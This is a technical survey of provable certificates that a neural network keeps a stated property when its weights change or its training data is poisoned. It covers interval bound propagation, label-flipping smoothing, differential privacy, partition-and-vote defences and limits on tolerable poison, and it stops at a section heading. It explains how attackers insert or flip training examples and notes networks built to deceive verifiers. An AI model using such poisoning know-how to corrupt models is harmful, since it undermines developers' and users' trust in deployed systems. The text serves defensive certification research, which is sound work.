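# Formal certificates over weight changes and poisoned training data

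## What is certified, and over which set of models

A certificate for a neural network is a proof, usually produced by a computer program, that the network keeps a stated property. Most research on such proofs considers changes to the input, proving, for instance, that no slight change to a photograph's pixels can alter the label a classifier gives it. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) notes this focus on inputs and that several of the failures certification authorities care about change the network's stored numbers instead.

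A model's weights also change for ordinary reasons. Developers update their models, customers adapt them to their own data, and anyone who can slip examples into a training set has some influence over the resulting model. A proof that accounts for these changes has to cover a whole set of possible networks rather than one fixed network, and what it guarantees depends mostly on how that set is defined.

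### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output, where θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the function does. In a plain network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The constants count as weights too. The most common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

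Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on some training examples, and calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which that score gets worse fastest. The training program takes a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − α × (average gradient over a batch of examples)

Here α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. The program repeats this step many thousands of times with different batches. A checkpoint is one saved setting of the weights.

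Fine-tuning means starting from a checkpoint and training further on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each adapted copy of GPT-3 is another 175 billion numbers to store. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the low-rank adapter, which freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries, but a correction of rank 4 (the number of columns in B and of rows in A) has only 98,304 trainable numbers. When Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 adapters to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, the file for one adapted model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

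B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and discard the two factors, which *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes as the normal way to run such a model. The result is an ordinary checkpoint of ordinary size. Although the adapter has few trainable numbers, adding BA in general changes all 151 million entries of the matrix, because each entry of BA combines a row of B with a column of A.

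### What a test of one checkpoint leaves open

Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), and its checkpoint has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. For the input x = 1, the output must stay above 5. The checkpoint passes this test because its output is 3 × 2 = 6. If fine-tuning then lowers w₁ to 1.6, the output drops to 4.8 and the requirement fails. The fine-tuned network is a different function from the one tested at x = 1, and the original passing score doesn't show how quickly the output falls as the weights change.

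Testing a sample of descendants as well is of limited help, because the sample can miss the bad ones. This happens even with inputs, which researchers have searched much more thoroughly. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a small image classifier on which a standard attack, run for 200 steps from ten random starting points, failed to change the label of an "eight". Exhaustive search then found an altered image, within the same tolerance, that the classifier labelled "two". The space of possible weight changes is far larger. If each of p weights can go either up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2ᵖ combinations, already more than a billion at p = 30.

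Every update calls for a fresh evaluation of the whole model. Even well-meant fine-tuning, for example, can remove a language model's safety training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) points out that re-evaluation is often impractical, because it is slow and expensive or because the original data are unavailable.

### Specifications and sound methods

The property that a certificate proves is called the specification, and it must be precise enough for a program to check, which "the model is safe" is not. Gowal and colleagues use linear inequalities on the outputs, for example that the score for "eight" stays above the score for every other digit, for all images in some set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use a function φ that scores the model on each example, with lower scores being better, and require the average score not to exceed a threshold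 δ. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then δ = 0.1 requires at least 90 percent accuracy. Because this specification limits only the average, a model can stay at 90 percent accuracy while some of its answers change from right to wrong.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) considers programs that try to prove a specification and return "true", "false" or "unknown". Such a program is sound if the specification holds whenever the program returns "true", and complete if the program returns "true" whenever the specification holds. Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms.

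A guarantee must be sound, but a method can give up completeness to save computation. Suppose the specification is that the output stays at or above zero over some set. Finding the exact minimum over a set of inputs is NP-complete in general, so the running time of any known method can become impractically long as the network grows. A provable lower bound on the minimum is enough if it is at or above zero, because the minimum must then be too. *Fast and Complete* (2020) gives this argument for changed inputs, and the same argument holds for changed weights. If the lower bound is negative, however, the method has to return "unknown", and the user cannot tell whether the network violates the specification or the bound is just too loose.

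*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and uses "certification" for methods that, like its own, are sound but incomplete.

The proofs apply to an ideal network that computes with real numbers, but actual hardware rounds. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such differences, and every verifier they tested certified bounds that the running network broke. They designed those networks to deceive, so the result is not evidence that honestly trained networks deviate far from their certificates, but it matters much more for a model from an untrusted source.

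### Two sets of networks

One way to draw the set is by distance. Let W be a region of weight settings around a checkpoint and X a set of inputs. A region certificate is a proof that

for every θ in W and every x in X, the output f(x; θ) meets the specification.

Wurm states the same condition formally under the name WSAFE. The set X may hold a single input, a finite test set or a continuous range of inputs, and the condition needs only slight rewording to cover an average over a test set. It doesn't mention training, so the proof covers any weights in W, whether they came from gradient descent, another algorithm or a memory fault that flipped a bit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider this a main advantage, because nobody has to know in advance which data or method the next update will use. However, the proof must also hold at weight settings that no sensible training run would reach,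 and it fails if even one setting in W violates the condition.

The other way starts from the data. Let D be the training set and let M be the training procedure, which turns a dataset into final weights M(D). The poisoning budget k is the largest number of examples that an adversary may insert, delete or alter. A poisoning certificate is a proof that

for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most k examples, the model with weights M(D′) meets the specification.

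Sosnin and colleagues separate three kinds of tampering. The adversary may remove up to k examples, change the features and labels of up to k examples by a limited amount, or replace up to k examples with arbitrary ones. A replacement counts as one change here but as two under a rule that counts insertions and deletions separately, so budgets from different papers may not be directly comparable. Checking every case is infeasible under any of these rules. For example, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to delete exactly ten examples from a dataset of 10,000.

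The procedure M stays fixed throughout. For Sosnin and colleagues, this means the same starting weights, the same order of examples and the same settings, such as the learning rate and number of steps. Their certificates hold only under those assumptions. They say the assumptions can be relaxed, but that doing so requires more computation and weakens the bounds.

A small example shows how much a certificate can depend on the training procedure. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its output, and is fitted by mean squared error to 100 labels, sixty of them 1 and forty of them 0. The adversary may flip labels, and the specification is that θ stays above 0.5. If the model is trained to convergence, θ equals the average label, 0.6. Each flip lowers the average by at most 0.01, so the specification holds under any nine flips and can fail at ten. The certified radius, the largest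 change for which the certificate holds, is therefore 9. If the model is instead trained on the same data for only one gradient step, starting from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.25, θ ends at 0.8. Each flip then lowers θ by at most 0.005, and the certified radius is 59. The second radius is larger mainly because the model has hardly learned anything, and a large radius in other poisoning certificates may have the same explanation.

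A poisoning certificate therefore no longer applies if the training recipe changes, whereas a region certificate would stay valid. However, a poisoning certificate does not assume that the weights stay close to any particular checkpoint. If W can be proved to contain the reachable weight set, meaning every final weight setting the permitted datasets could produce, then a region certificate for W is also a poisoning certificate.

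### Boxes, balls and low-rank regions

The simplest region W is a box, which gives each weight its own interval from θᵢ − δᵢ to θᵢ + δᵢ, where θᵢ is the weight's value at the checkpoint. Setting δᵢ = 0 freezes that weight. Boxes are convenient because a program can treat the weights one at a time.

A ball instead limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights, to a radius ρ. One weight may change by as much as ρ if the others stay fixed, or many may each change a little. The two shapes differ greatly in large models. A box in which each of p weights can move by ε has corners at distance ε√p from the centre, so for 7 billion weights and ε = 0.001 the corners are about 84 away. A ball large enough to hold that box would also let any single weight move by about 84.

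Low-rank adapters suggest another way to define the set of models. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) stresses that rank counts the independent directions in which a change to a matrix acts, while a norm measures the change's magnitude. An ordinary adapter adds a product BA to a weight matrix and caps only the rank of BA. Multiplying B by a thousand leaves that rank unchanged, so "all rank-4 adapters" is an unbounded set, and hardly any interesting specification could hold over it. A usable set needs both limits, rank at most r and norm at most δ. The paper introduces adapters that satisfy both automatically during training. They were designed for stable training and less forgetting rather than for proofs, but a certificate over adapters would need a set of this form.

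A 2-by-2 weight matrix is enough to show how the shapes differ. In the table, the box allows each weight to move by up to 0.1, the ball has radius 0.15, and the low-rank region allows changes of rank 1 with norm at most 0.25. For both the ball and the low-rank region, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.

| Change to the matrix | Norm | In the box | In the ball | In the low-rank region |
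|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four weights rise by 0.1 | 0.20 | yes | no | yes |
| Only the two diagonal weights rise by 0.1 | 0.14 | yes | yes | no, its rank is 2 |
| One weight rises by 0.14 | 0.14 | no | yes | yes |

The low-rank region is hard to compute with. If the four changes are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the rank is at most 1 exactly when ad = bc, which describes a thin curved surface and not a solid. A simple solution is to enclose the region in a box. No entry of a matrix is larger than the norm of the matrix, so a box of half-width δ contains every change of norm at most δ, and a certificate for the box also covers the region inside it. This is sound but loose, because the proof must also cover the many changes in the box that no small adapter could make. Some shapes fit more closely than a box and are still manageable. Sosnin and colleagues consider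 polytopes, which are solids with flat sides, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also consider zonotopes, which can be pictured as stretched and sheared boxes. Both shapes can represent the tendency of two weights to change together.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to certify a box is interval bound propagation, which pushes a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues used it for changed inputs. For changed weights the arithmetic is much the same, with an interval in place of each weight, and it needs only a few rules:

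- Sum: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Difference: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
- Product: take the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.
- ReLU, or any other increasing function: apply it to both ends.

The earlier example network has output w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), again with x = 1. Let the weights vary within the box w₁ = 2 ± 0.1 and w₂ = 3 ± 0.1. The product h = w₁ · x lies in [1.9, 2.1], which is entirely positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The output w₂ · h therefore lies between 2.9 × 1.9 = 5.51 and 3.1 × 2.1 = 6.51. These few multiplications certify "output above 5" for all of the infinitely many networks in the box. The descendant with w₁ = 1.6 that failed earlier lies outside it. On a full-sized network, the whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once, according to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues.

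The bounds here are exact because each uncertain number enters the calculation only once. For example, w₁ = 1.9 and w₂ = 2.9 give 5.51. Now suppose h stays in [1.9, 2.1], the next layer computes 3h and 2h, and the specification concerns their difference. That difference is h, so its true range is [1.9, 2.1]. The interval rules put 3h in [5.7, 6.3] and 2h in [3.8, 4.2], which puts the difference in [1.5, 2.5]. This range is sound because it contains the true one, but reaching 1.5 would require h to be 1.9 in 3h and 2.1 in 2h at the same time. The method therefore cannot certify that the difference is above 1.8, even though it is. Intervals record how far each quantity can vary, but not that two quantities vary together.

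Gowal and colleagues partly fix this by merging the last layer with the specification before computing any bounds. In the example, this means computing 3 − 2 = 1 first and then bounding 1 · h, which gives [1.9, 2.1] and certifies the claim. Merging still helps when the last layer's own weights are each uncertain by 0.1, raising the lower bound on the difference from 1.10 to 1.52. But it works only at the end of the network, because further back a ReLU sits between one layer and the next, so their matrices can't be combined into one.

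In a real network each hidden value feeds many others, so the same kind of slack arises at every layer and carries into the next layer's intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds get looser with both depth and width, and that intervals on the early layers loosen them disproportionately. A network may therefore tolerate a box even when the computed bounds are too loose to prove it. Sosnin and colleagues describe more exact methods, but these require solving optimisation problems at each training step, and the most precise of those problems are NP-hard.

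How loose the bounds are also depends on the network. When Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers with the interval bound as part of the loss, the bound was fairly tight for the resulting weights. On handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the best verified error (the share of test images that a classifier gets wrong or for which no proof succeeds) fell from 3.67 to 2.23 percent, as measured with an exact solver. This result is encouraging, but it concerned changes to pixels rather than weights, and it required training the network for this purpose from the start, which is usually not an option for someone who wants to certify a finished language model.

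A developer who publishes a large model cannot know who will fine-tune it or on what data. At most, the developer can assume a limit on how far the weights will move or how many training examples will be corrupt. Given such a limit, could a region certificate or a poisoning certificate guarantee anything about every model that fine-tuning might produce?

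## Certificates against poisoned training data, 2017 to 2023

The best-known methods from 2017 to 2023 for certifying a model against poisoned data avoid the direct approach of computing the reachable weight set and checking every model in it. The earliest bounds the average loss of a simple classifier without working out its weights. Most of the later ones alter the training procedure so that no single example has much influence, which keeps the proof short even for a deep network. These later certificates cover only models trained in the altered way, so they don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent.

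### A bound on the average loss

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) considers an attacker who can add examples to a training set but cannot change those already in it. The poison fraction is the number of added examples divided by the number of clean ones. The defender discards examples outside a feasible set F as outliers, then trains a linear classifier on the rest.

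The bound rests on a simple fact about training. The trained model has the lowest total loss on its training data, so no other setting θ of the weights does better on that data. Pick any θ. Its loss on the poisoned dataset comes partly from the clean examples and partly from the poison, and each poisoned example has to lie in F to survive the filter. Dividing by the number of clean examples gives

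clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + poison fraction × (largest loss of θ on any point in F).

The left side can omit the trained model's loss on the poison because a loss is never negative. Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point in F. Then a poison fraction of 30 percent cannot push the trained model's clean loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09, whatever the poisoned examples are. Since the inequality holds for every θ, an algorithm can search for the θ that makes the right side smallest. At each step, it finds the feasible point with the largest loss and adjusts θ to reduce the bound. The points it finds form a real attack, and comparing the damage from that attack with the bound shows how loose the bound is.

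This inequality gives a guarantee about new data only under two assumptions. Loss on the clean training examples must be close to loss on new ones, which is reasonable for a large dataset and a suitably regularized model. The filter must also not remove important clean examples, because the derivation assumes all the clean data remains. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore call their bound approximate. They intended it for comparing defences at the design stage, since computing it requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have.

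"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" (2017) tested a filter that removes examples too far from the centre of their own class. With a poison fraction of 30 percent, the certified error was at most 7 percent on MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, and 10 percent on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. None of the attacks tried raised the error above 4 percent on either dataset. Film reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack, and a poison fraction of 3 percent raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The classifier's input was a list of which of 89,527 words each review contained. Most of those words have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker had many ways to construct poisoned examples that the filter would keep.

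The image results depend on a filter that uses the true class centres, which no real defender has. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attacker with a 30 percent poison fraction could shift them, and the error on MNIST-1-7 rose from 1 to 40 percent. Both image datasets remained safe up to a poison fraction of about 5 percent.

The method does not cover deep networks. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which holds when the loss is convex (has no local minima to get stuck in). An attacker could steer a neural network's training into a bad local minimum, and Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds are then no longer valid. Because the method bounds only the average loss, it also gives poor protection against an attacker who wants one particular mistake, such as the approval of a single fraudulent loan application.

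### Smoothing over the training labels

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) certified each prediction separately against an adversary who can flip training labels but cannot change the examples themselves.

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against altered inputs. One adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved the noise to the training set. They treat training followed by one prediction as a single function, whose input is the list of training labels. The smoothed classifier flips each label with probability q, trains on the result, predicts, and returns the answer that wins most often over all the random flips. If an adversary has already flipped a few labels, the noisy lists come from a slightly different distribution,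 but the two distributions overlap so heavily that the vote can't shift far. When the winning answer has a share p of the vote, no adversary can change it with r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.3 and a vote share of 0.99, the formula certifies 4 flips. Raising the noise to q = 0.45 would certify 80 at the same vote share. But labels that noisy carry little information, so the vote share would fall, and at a vote share of 0.6 the formula certifies only one flip. A calculation that needs more compute roughly doubles the number of flips certified for a given vote share.

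This procedure, carried out literally, would require training many models for every prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided that by training only a final linear layer, by least squares, on top of fixed features. The output is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and a standard inequality bounds how often random flips push this sum past the decision threshold. The method therefore doesn't require training any models on randomly flipped labels, and the certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The features must come from a source that the flipped labels cannot affect, such as a network trained on other data.

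On Dogfish, an attacker needed at most 23 label flips to change more than 99 percent of an undefended model's test predictions. Against 23 flips, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 81.3 percent of the test images. The method did less well on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, where it certified half of the test images against 175 flips, about 0.35 percent of the labels.

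Extending the idea from labels to images proved difficult. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) points out that the certificate from a 2020 method by Weber and colleagues limits the total change across all pixels of all training images. The largest radius that Weber and colleagues reported for the 13,007 images of ones and sevens was 2 pixels. With a deep network, the method also needs many models, each trained on a noisy copy of the whole dataset. Noise can also be added to the weights, which leads to region certificates.

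### Differential privacy as a certificate

Some developers already add noise during training to protect privacy. A randomized training procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. An outcome can be any set of final models, such as all those that label a certain email as spam. The definition is meant to prevent anyone from inferring whether a particular person's record was in the data. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that differential privacy also limits poisoning.

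Let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dₖ a version with k changed examples. The adversary can get from one to the other by changing one example at a time, and each step multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε:

P(outcome given Dₖ) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome given Dₖ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome given D₀).

The same chain run backwards shows that no probability can fall by more than a factor of e^(kε). Ma and colleagues used this to bound what an attacker can achieve. An attacker who wants to reduce the expected value of some non-negative quantity by a factor of τ must make at least (1/ε) × ln τ changes. The quantity could be, for example, the distance between the trained weights and a target. At ε = 0.1, halving it takes at least seven changes.

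The chain also certifies individual predictions. Suppose ε = 0.1 and, over the randomness of training, the model labels an input "safe" with probability 0.9 and "unsafe" with probability 0.1. After k changes, the probability of "safe" is at least 0.9 × e^(−0.1k) and the probability of "unsafe" is at most 0.1 × e^(0.1k). At k = 10 these bounds are 0.331 and 0.272, so "safe" is still the more probable label. At k = 11 they are 0.2996 and 0.3004, which no longer guarantees that "safe" is more probable, so the certified radius under this rule is 10.

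The rule is somewhat conservative, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so the two bounds cannot both be reached. With only two labels, keeping "unsafe" below 0.5 is enough, which certifies 16 changes. Either way, the certificate covers only the most probable label, which a user can find only by training several models. If the data contains ten poisoned examples, the probability that a single trained model answers "unsafe" may rise from 0.1 to as much as 0.27.

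The guarantee weakens quickly as the exponent grows. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and ε is above 1.61, neither rule certifies even one change. At ε = 8, a single changed example could multiply the probability of a bad outcome by nearly 3,000. Methods that add Gaussian noise also satisfy only a weaker definition, which allows an additional probability δ. This allowance also grows with k, reaching about 16δ for ten changes at ε = 0.1, by the formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022).

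Xie and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many users jointly train a model without handing over their data. A malicious user controls a whole local dataset and can also tamper with weight updates, so it makes sense to count the budget in users instead of examples. The server limits the size of each user's update and adds noise to the sum. In experiments on images and tweets, they found that stronger privacy always improved the bound on the attacker's cost but sometimes reduced the number of certified predictions, because noise lowers ε but also makes the model less accurate. In the earlier example, if halving ε to 0.05 brought the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the certified radius would drop to 4 under either rule.

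### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi obtained certificates for deep networks without adding noise. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation, is the standard partition-and-vote defence. It splits the training set into disjoint shards, trains a separate classifier on each, and returns the label with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one shard, so it changes one classifier and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. Since k changes shrink the lead by at most 2k, a lead of at least 2k + 1 certifies the prediction against up to k insertions or deletions.

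With 250 shards, the leading label might receive 160 votes, the runner-up 70 and other labels 20. The lead of 90 exceeds the 89 needed for a budget of 44, so the prediction is certified for k = 44. With 45 changes, the adversary could force a tie at 115 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed order, so the radius is 45 if the leading label comes before the runner-up. An altered example counts as two changes because it may affect two shards, so a radius of 44 covers 22 altered examples.

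The proof doesn't depend on the classifiers' internals, so they can have any architecture. It assumes that the adversary fully controls any shard containing a poisoned example. This makes the proof simple and general, but also pessimistic, since one bad example among a thousand good ones rarely determines what a network learns.

To ensure that one change affects only one shard, Levine and Feizi compute each image's shard from the image itself, using the sum of its pixel values. If the shard depended on the image's position in the file, inserting a new image at the top could move all the others. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed, so that an untouched shard always produces the same classifier.

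The evaluation used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median radius in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Shards | Examples per shard | Accuracy without poison | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
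| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

The radius cannot exceed half the number of shards, so a large radius needs many shards, which leaves fewer examples for each classifier. Twenty images per shard are enough for MNIST because classifiers that are right only half the time still contribute to a clear majority. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 cut the accuracy of the individual classifiers from 56 to 35 percent, and the radius fell even though the maximum possible radius had risen. The best CIFAR-10 result in the table certifies against nine changes among 50,000 examples, or 0.018 percent of the data.

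Results are far better if the adversary can only flip labels. The images are then clean, so every classifier can learn features from all of them, and only the labels need to be split into shards. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this version kept 89 percent accuracy and had a median radius of 392 flips, against 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues. On the ones and sevens, a specialized form correctly classified 95.5 percent of test images and certified them against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. A radius that close to half the dataset is plausible only because the images already form two groups without labels, so the labels are needed mainly to identify which group is which digit.

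A pretrained model supplies good features in much the same way, so a fine-tuning dataset split into small shards could support a useful vote if each classifier started from a strong checkpoint. The certificate would not protect against poison in the pretraining data, and it would cover only the vote, not any single fine-tuned model. Averaging the models' weights into one checkpoint would invalidate the proof, because one poisoned shard can shift an average by an arbitrary amount. The user therefore has to keep and run every model, and the experiments above used from 50 to 3,000 of them. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, though later work adapted it to generated text.

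### Getting more out of the votes

Bagging, an older technique, trains each classifier on a random subsample of the data, so one example can land in several subsamples or in none. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that bagging gives a certificate too. If 100 of 60,000 examples are poisoned, a random subsample of 50 has about a 92 percent chance of containing none of them, so the poison can influence only about 8 percent of the votes. On MNIST, they reported 91.1 percent certified accuracy against 100 insertions, deletions or alterations. They also showed that their radius is the largest that can be proved without assumptions about the algorithm that trains the individual classifiers. However, the proof assumes a vote over all possible subsamples, and in practice one can train classifiers on only some of them, so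 the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Levine and Feizi report that bagging's median radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than those of their own method.

All these radii apply to one prediction at a time. They allow the adversary to choose a different poisoned dataset for each test image, whereas a real attacker must choose one for all of them. For example, an attacker who can corrupt five of 50 shards might be able to change the label of either of two images but not both, because each requires corrupting a different five. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, accounted for this by computing the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset can change. This is an integer programming problem, with yes-or-no variables for what the adversary corrupts. They also replaced bagging's random draws with a fixed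 hash rule that limits how many subsamples any one example can appear in, which improved robustness with almost no drawback.

Finite Aggregation (2022) extends Deep Partition Aggregation by splitting the training data into smaller pieces and training each classifier on several of them. Each example then influences more than one classifier, but a fixed rule determines which ones. The certificate can therefore use those classifiers' actual votes instead of assuming that every poisoned example takes a vote from the leading label. Some of those classifiers will already have voted for another label, so the adversary gains less by corrupting them.

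Run-Off Election (2023) keeps the shards but counts votes in two rounds. After the first round, every classifier votes again between the top two labels, choosing whichever it scores higher. In the example with 250 shards, the 20 classifiers that voted for minor labels would now choose between the top two. If all of them chose the leader, it would win 180 to 70, and its lead of 110 could withstand 54 changes in that round. The certificate must also ensure that the adversary cannot change which two labels reach the second round, so the radius is the smaller of the numbers of changes that the two rounds can withstand.

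These refinements make better use of the same votes, but they still need classifiers that learn well from a small part of the data.

### How much poison any defence can survive

The small radii on CIFAR-10 could reflect weak methods or a hard limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a limit that depends on how quickly a task can be learned from clean data. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner reliably predicts the label. The conjecture is that no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n insertions and deletions, and that beyond this number an adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce the defence to random guessing. The formal statement excludes learners that ignore the data and have the right answer built in.

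For N = 50,000 and n = 500, the limit is around 100 poisoned examples. At that level, one example in 500 is poisoned, so a random sample just large enough to learn from contains one poisoned example on average. Deep Partition Aggregation comes fairly close to this limit. It could use 100 shards of 500 examples each, and if 80 classifiers voted for the right label and 10 for the runner-up, it would certify 34 changes. If the conjecture holds, partition-and-vote and Finite Aggregation are both optimal up to a constant factor, provided that their classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

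Improving the defence then means finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with better data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). The new classifiers matched the old accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB, so the data could be split into more shards. At similar accuracy, the number of changes that the vote tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, and these gains are useful whether or not the conjecture is true.

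What Wang and colleagues actually prove concerns three idealized tasks:

- **Naming groups.** The inputs already fall into c perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of c examples, and poisoning about N/c of them defeats any defence.
- **Memorizing.** There are m unrelated inputs, each with its own label, so the learner has to see an input to know its label. The corresponding figures are m and N/m.
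- **Gaussian clouds.** Each class is a round cloud of points, and the learner has to decide which centre is nearest. The more the two nearest classes overlap, the more examples it needs and the less poison it survives.

They support the general claim with an argument about telling two distributions apart. Suppose the data could come from either of two sources with different correct answers, and let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/d examples to tell which source it has. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing dN examples on average. If n is about 1/d, the attacker needs about N/n changes, which matches the conjecture.

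But 1/d is only a minimum, and a learner may need many more examples. Suppose all the training examples are copies of one input, and 55 percent of them have the right label. A majority over about 160 labels is right nine times in ten, so with N = 50,000 the ratio N/n is about 300. But the right label leads by about 5,000 among all 50,000, so an attacker would have to flip about 2,500 labels to overturn it. This discrepancy grows without limit as the labels get closer to an even split, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture therefore seems too strong if taken literally for every task. It is more believable where labels are nearly always right, as in the image benchmarks.

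The first of the three tasks is the most relevant to fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues describe it as classification on top of a perfect pretrained feature extractor. If a pretrained model reduced n from 500 to 10, the limit for 50,000 examples would rise from about 100 poisoned examples to about 5,000. A fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples might then tolerate about 100 poisoned ones. No real model has perfect features, but the direction of the effect agrees with the label-flipping results on CIFAR-10.

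### Certifying that a prediction is correct

A prediction can be immune to poison and still be wrong, as when a spam filter ignores its training data and passes every email. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that returns a label with a number η, and guarantees that the label is correct as long as the adversary corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data. The guarantee assumes that some function in a known class, such as all linear boundaries, labels the clean data perfectly.

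The learner considers every function in the class that disagrees with at most a fraction η of the training labels it received. If the adversary corrupted at most that fraction of the training data, the true function is among them. If all of these functions give the test input the same label, that label is correct. To find the largest η for which this works, the learner can fit the data once for each label the test input could have, requiring the function to assign that label, and compare the training errors. If the best fit has zero error with "yes" and 5 percent error with "no", then "yes" is correct as long as less than 5 percent of the training data is corrupted.

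Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this kind of guarantee can cover more test inputs than this one. Suppose two functions disagree on the test input but on at most a fraction 2η of the training examples. The adversary can label half of the disputed examples with one function and half with the other. The resulting dataset is within a fraction η of what either function would have produced, so no learner can tell which function is the true one or safely commit to an answer. Wang and colleagues also rely on making two possible tasks look alike. Their conjecture covers many more kinds of task, but the limit here is a theorem.

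The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For linear boundaries through uniformly spread data in nine dimensions, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner can certify its predictions on over 80 percent of inputs when 1 percent of a large dataset is poisoned. The uncovered share in their formula grows with the square root of the dimension, and at 230 dimensions the formula no longer guarantees any coverage. The method has a more basic problem with large neural networks, which can often fit their training data perfectly while assigning any chosen label to a new input. The two fits, each forced to give the input a different label, then have equal error, so the learner has to abstain.

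## Certificates over a region of weights, from 2020

The poisoning certificates described so far limit how an adversary can change the training data, but not how far the weights can move. A region certificate instead covers any weight change up to a certain distance, whatever caused it. The researchers who developed these certificates from 2020 onwards were mostly concerned with memory faults, compression and stolen models, so few compared the certified distance with how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In the one set of experiments below that allows the comparison, fine-tuning moved the weights beyond the certified distance within the first pass over the data.

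### Linear bounds through the layers

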